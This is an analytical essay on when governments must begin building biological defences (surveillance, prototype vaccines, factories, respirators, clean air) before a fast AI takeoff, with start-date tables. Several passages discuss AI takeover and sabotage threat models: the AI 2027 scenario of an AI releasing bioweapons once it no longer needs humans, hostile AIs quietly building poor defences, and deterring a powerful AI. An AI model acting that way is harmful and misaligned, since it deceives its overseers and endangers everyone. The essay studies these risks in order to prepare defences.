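Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between AI first being able to help attackers and that help becoming widely available. She argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments should use this time to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do. The buffer is limited because any fixed level of AI ability quickly becomes cheaper. Toner says a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip within a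 couple of years.

Her buffer can start before first help, as soon as experts can clearly forecast the ability. Better forecasting therefore makes it start earlier, and delaying wide access makes it end later. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also urges governments to reduce the harm that widely available AI would do, because controlling AI itself becomes less feasible as more developers build it.

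#### How long is the buffer?

AI Futures Project's summer update put the best Chinese models about seven months behind the American leaders on an index that combines many benchmarks. The earlier *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the gap at four months but warned that the true gap might be larger, because no Chinese model seemed to match Claude Mythos Preview, a leading American model. The gap matters because many Chinese developers let anyone download their models. Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* notes that once a model runs on a user's own hardware, its developer can no longer detect misuse or enforce safeguards.

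A reasonable estimate of the buffer is therefore about seven months for a group that can afford to run a large model and about two years for someone with a home computer. Both figures describe the gap in general ability, and the gap in biology could be longer or shorter.

Some of that time has probably passed already. Toner thought the buffer had begun for certain kinds of help to novices, and cited OpenAI's statement, made about its early 2025 tool Deep Research, that its models were "on the cusp" of providing such help. A two-year buffer that began then would end in early 2027, and a seven-month one would have ended in 2025. More dangerous abilities would each have their own, later buffer.

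Takeoff could lengthen these buffers. Suppose the leading company makes three years of progress in one year while a follower seven months behind continues at the normal pace. The follower would reach the leader's new level 31 months after the leader did. But followers can copy published methods, learn from the leader's products and automate their own research. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, in which case the lag could stay close to seven months even as the leader sped up.

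### The argument for an early start

The case for starting before takeoff has three premises:

- Building most biological defences takes years.
- AI can shorten only part of that time.
- The danger may come early in takeoff.

If all three are true and takeoff lasts only months, a government that waits for takeoff to begin will still be building its defences when the danger arrives.

#### Does building really take years?

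At today's pace, vaccine factories and prototype vaccines can clearly be finished during a takeoff lasting months. Other kinds of defence take even longer. Generous and colleagues note that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to American nuclear warheads typically take a decade. They argue that defence planners have always relied on science advancing at a pace they could roughly match, and that AI will end this.

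The premise is weaker for respirators and other goods that factories already make, and for adding sites to a working surveillance network, which can take only months. The long build times apply mainly to defences that need new buildings, newly trained staff or human trials.

#### How much of that time could AI remove?

AI has so far helped mostly with thinking and paperwork, which are a small part of the total work. Robots that could speed up the physical work would probably arrive later than better software, because someone has to manufacture them. Lifland agrees that automating hardware takes longer, though he thinks it might make a substantial difference to takeoff within a year.

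This order means that most of AI's help could come after it is needed. Suppose takeoff lasts 12 months and the speed of construction rises steadily from normal to ten times normal. By the end, builders would have done 66 months' worth of ordinary work, enough for a vaccine plant that normally takes five years to build, but they would have done less than 20 months' worth by the halfway point.

Human decisions may speed up the least. Kokotajlo expects AI advisers to help people keep up, but points out that social change depends on humans who think no faster than before. An agreement among 50 regulators, or a permit that needs a public hearing, depends on such people.

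The premise is therefore strong at the start of takeoff and weakens as takeoff continues. It could fail completely if robots were already common when takeoff began.

#### Would the danger come early?

Sotos (2021) argues in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* that people using specialised software are a more immediate threat than superintelligence. A superintelligence must by definition be excellent at biology and nearly everything else, so software that is excellent only at biology should come first. A malicious person could use that software before superintelligence exists.

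An attack would not necessarily follow at once, because few people want to cause a pandemic, and those who do would still face practical obstacles that software can't remove. Sotos himself says that even a superintelligence would have to wait for physical supplies, which would give people a chance to frustrate its plans.

An AI that wanted to replace humanity might also have reason to wait before attacking. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the AI uses biological weapons only in mid-2030, after robots have built enough industry for it to survive without people. Human attackers wouldn't need that industry, so the danger from them could come early in takeoff or before it, while the danger from AI itself might come near the end.

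This is the least certain of the three premises. But if takeoff lasts a year or less, the argument doesn't need it for factories and prototype vaccines, because they would still be unfinished when takeoff ended.

### The latest safe start dates

How far before takeoff work must begin depends on how much ordinary building time is left over once AI has helped:

head start = build time − (speed-up × months from start of takeoff to danger)

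Suppose a national surveillance network takes 30 months to build, AI doubles the pace once takeoff starts, and the danger comes six months into takeoff. Those six months would cover 12 months of ordinary work, so the other 18 months of work would have to be done before takeoff. If the formula gives a negative number, work can begin after takeoff starts.

The table applies this to takeoffs of three lengths, with the danger arriving halfway through each. Most of the build times are midpoints or upper ends of estimates for each defence. The four-year build time for clean-air equipment and all the speed-ups are guesses. Respirators and air cleaners get the higher speed-up because they are simpler to make than vaccines. Each date is the latest time to start, counted from the beginning of takeoff.

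| Defence | Build time | Speed-up | 6-month takeoff | 12-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National surveillance network | 30 months | 2 times | 24 months before | 18 months before | 3 months after |
| Library of prototype vaccines | 78 months | 2 times | 72 months before | 66 months before | 42 months before |
| New vaccine factory | 60 months | 2 times | 54 months before | 48 months before | 24 months before |
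| 50 million respirators | 24 months | 3 times | 15 months before | 6 months before | 10 months after |
| Clean-air equipment in buildings | 48 months | 3 times | 39 months before | 30 months before | 2 months after |

With a six-month or 12-month takeoff, work on every defence in the table has to start before the takeoff does. Even a three-year takeoff is too short to build the vaccine library and the factory. Work on these two could wait until the takeoff began only if it lasted much longer than three years. Lifland regards slow takeoffs as less pressing because people can deal with them later, a reason that would not apply to these two defences in a shorter takeoff.

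If the danger does not arrive until takeoff ends, the work can start later. In a 12-month takeoff, people could wait until four months in to order respirators, but they would still have to start the factory 36 months before takeoff and the vaccine library 54 months before. In a 36-month takeoff, only the library would have to be started before takeoff, six months ahead.

Suppose takeoff starts at the end of 2028, Kokotajlo's median, lasts 12 months and becomes dangerous halfway through. Work on the surveillance network would have to start by mid-2027 and on the respirators by mid-2028. The deadline for clean-air equipment passed in mid-2026, for factories at the end of 2024, and for the vaccine library in mid-2023. If takeoff started four years later, at the end of 2032, people could still begin all five on time, but they would have to start the library by mid-2027.

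The missed deadlines are less alarming than they look because some of the groundwork already exists. CEPI has projects on 13 virus families, and several companies have factories that can make mRNA vaccines. But even with a finished library and factory, a fast response would still take months.

#### How fast would building have to be?

Because the speed-ups are guesses, the next table instead shows how much faster than normal the work would have to go, on average, for people to start on the first day of takeoff and finish by the halfway point.

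| Defence | 6-month takeoff | 12-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| National surveillance network | 10 times | 5 times | 1.7 times |
| Library of prototype vaccines | 26 times | 13 times | 4.3 times |
| New vaccine factory | 20 times | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 50 million respirators | 8 times | 4 times | 1.3 times |
| Clean-air equipment in buildings | 16 times | 8 times | 2.7 times |

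Someone who expects a three-year takeoff can reasonably plan to order respirators after it starts. Leaving factories until the start of a 12-month takeoff means assuming that people and robots will build ten times faster almost immediately. The vaccine library is harder still, because even if teams tested many vaccines at once, each would have to get through animal studies and early human trials in six months.

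#### What can wait?

Most defences include some work that can wait and some that can't.

| Defence | What can wait until takeoff | What has to exist first |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Adding sites, analysing data | A working laboratory network, trained staff, rules for acting on results |
| Prototype vaccines | Designing the final vaccine | Human safety data, trial sites, regulators' agreement |
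| Factories | Switching existing lines to a new vaccine | Staffed plants on a suitable platform, stocks of scarce materials |
| Respirators | Most of the order, if the danger is at least eight months away | Running production lines, a reserve for the most essential workers |
| Building air | Home-made filters, more lamps and filter units | Agreed safety limits, trained installers, some factory capacity |

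Defences can be finished much sooner when there is an existing base to expand. If adding sites to a surveillance network normally takes six months and AI doubles the pace, the work would take three months, so people could start on the first day of a six-month takeoff and finish halfway through. Without an existing network, they would have to start two years before takeoff.

Very little can start from nothing in a short takeoff. Home-made fan-and-filter boxes are the best example.

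### Would a fast-moving world defend itself?

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, says he thinks *AI 2027* gives the attacker extraordinary technology while everyone else's defences stay much the same. He points out that even in the scenario's darker ending, AI has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

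Buterin suggests that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold, quick notice of infection threefold, and a general boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, for a combined 18-fold reduction. Measles patients who would otherwise infect 15 people each would then infect about 0.8, and the outbreak would shrink. But his full range is 10 to 20 times, and with a tenfold reduction each patient would infect 1.5 people, so the outbreak would keep growing. The figures are rough guesses, and he thinks better technology could do much more.

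Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, doubts that there would be a friendly AI strong enough to defend people, because the leading companies might have merged or all the best AIs might be working against humans. He thinks even a friendly AI would probably lose if it were six months behind. Another commenter, Abram Demski, added that if people relied on hostile AIs to develop their defences, the AIs could produce poor ones.

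Davidson disagreed in the same discussion. He thought a six-month lag would matter little because an AI takeover and a wide roll-out of physical infrastructure would both take years. This is a good reply if the attacker is an AI that must build its own industry before it can do without people. The attack in *AI 2027* comes about three years after superhuman AI arrives, which would give defenders time to install many lamps.

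A person misusing an AI model would not have to wait three years. Buterin's argument is therefore much better at showing that defence is possible late in takeoff than that people can safely start late. He also accepts that many of his measures would be unrealistic to deploy quickly in today's world. They also depend on local authorities controlling their own security, and on the leading AI being unable to immediately hack everyone's defences or to persuade people not to bother defending themselves.

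#### Could governments mobilise as they do in wartime?

A frightened government could spend almost without limit, suspend ordinary purchasing rules and run many projects at once. For example, during the response to COVID-19, manufacturers had made about 11 billion vaccine doses by the end of 2021, less than two years after scientists released the virus's genetic sequence.

But they did it by adapting existing factories, and shortages of trained staff still caused delays. Mobilisation multiplies the capacity a country already has, so it works far better for respirators than for a vaccine library that nobody has started.

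Governments would also have to recognise the emergency in time. If a takeoff lasted six months and became dangerous halfway through, a government that spent two months agreeing on a plan would have one month left to build. There is little reason to expect governments to act quickly before a visible disaster. Generous and colleagues describe a deep reluctance to pay for protection against threats that may never materialise. In reply to Buterin's essay, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky noted that even COVID-19 had not led to massive investment in defences.

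Some cheap preparation would make late mobilisation more realistic, but it has to start early. Gavi's First Response Fund, which releases money quickly in an outbreak, helped get mpox vaccines to Africa, though Gavi says the world still lacks a predictable source of money for larger campaigns. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends removing in advance the bureaucratic obstacles that would stop governments from using advanced AI, and helping more people understand the problem beforehand so that they can decide faster when it arrives. Governments could also sign emergency contracts and approve factory sites years ahead.

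#### Could limits on access buy enough time?

If developers keep dangerous abilities out of public models, wide access to those abilities comes later and defenders have longer to prepare. This delay is especially valuable once AI has sped up construction. At twice the normal pace, defenders could build in six months what would ordinarily take a year.

If access limits delayed the danger by six months, from the middle of a 12-month takeoff to its end, people could start the surveillance network six months before takeoff instead of 18. They could order respirators four months after takeoff began instead of six months before. They would still have to start the vaccine factory three years ahead.

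Developers can also give defenders a head start by letting them use the strongest models first. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* sets out a long-term plan to work through trusted life-science partners to strengthen biological resilience with AI.

But such limits are hard to maintain. Nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy and inspections, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that it was enforceable to some extent only because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium. AI models have no such ingredient. As the computing power needed for a given ability falls, a government would have to watch more and more people to stop them from getting it. Toner thinks a permanent ban of this kind would be ineffective and threaten freedom, though she supports modest delays.

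Slowing down the most advanced AI should be easier than restricting abilities that already exist. About 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres, according to Rodriguez and Cox, so inspectors would have a manageable number of places to check. An agreement like Plan A could delay the later dangers by years, but it would do little about models that people have already downloaded.

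#### Is partial protection worth having?

Half-finished defences can do a lot of good, so a government that has missed its start dates still has reason to begin. Suppose each patient infects three others after five days, and partly completed measures halve that number. In 100 days, 1,000 infections would grow to about 3.3 million, but without the measures they would reach billions well before then.

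A partial stockpile can protect essential workers, and *The Four Pillars* argues that this would give manufacturers time to make more equipment. Delivering 50 million respirators in two years requires about 2.1 million a month. At that pace, six months of deliveries would cover 12.6 million workers, just above the lowest estimate of the number needed to keep American infrastructure running.

Buterin makes a different case for incomplete defences. An AI that already held a powerful position would have a lot to lose from a failed attack, so a high chance of even partial failure could deter it. This argument makes sense for an attacker that weighs risks and benefits carefully, but it is much less convincing for a person who wants to cause harm whatever the consequences, or who doesn't know what defences exist.

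Partial protection would not contain the most contagious diseases. If each patient would otherwise infect 15 people, halving transmission still leaves more than seven, and the outbreak would spread through a country in weeks. In that case, protective equipment for essential workers would help more than a small improvement in everyone's air. Because a partly built vaccine factory would protect nobody, people who start late should fund defences that work in small quantities, such as respirators and filters.

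#### What if takeoff comes later than expected?

Much of the money spent on defences now could be wasted if takeoff is 15 years away, or if AI soon makes factories ten times cheaper to build. Stored filters expire, trained staff leave, and better technology may replace what people built. Governments might reasonably prefer to wait for better forecasts.

The cost of building defences too early varies widely. Replacing the filters for 50 million reusable respirators costs $500 million to $1 billion every five years, so buying the respirators five years too soon would waste about that much. Building a vaccine factory too soon is worse, because its staff must be paid every year even if there is no outbreak, though making routine vaccines there would cover some of the cost. Surveillance and prototype vaccines are the least likely to be wasted, because they are useful against natural outbreaks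 even if takeoff never comes.
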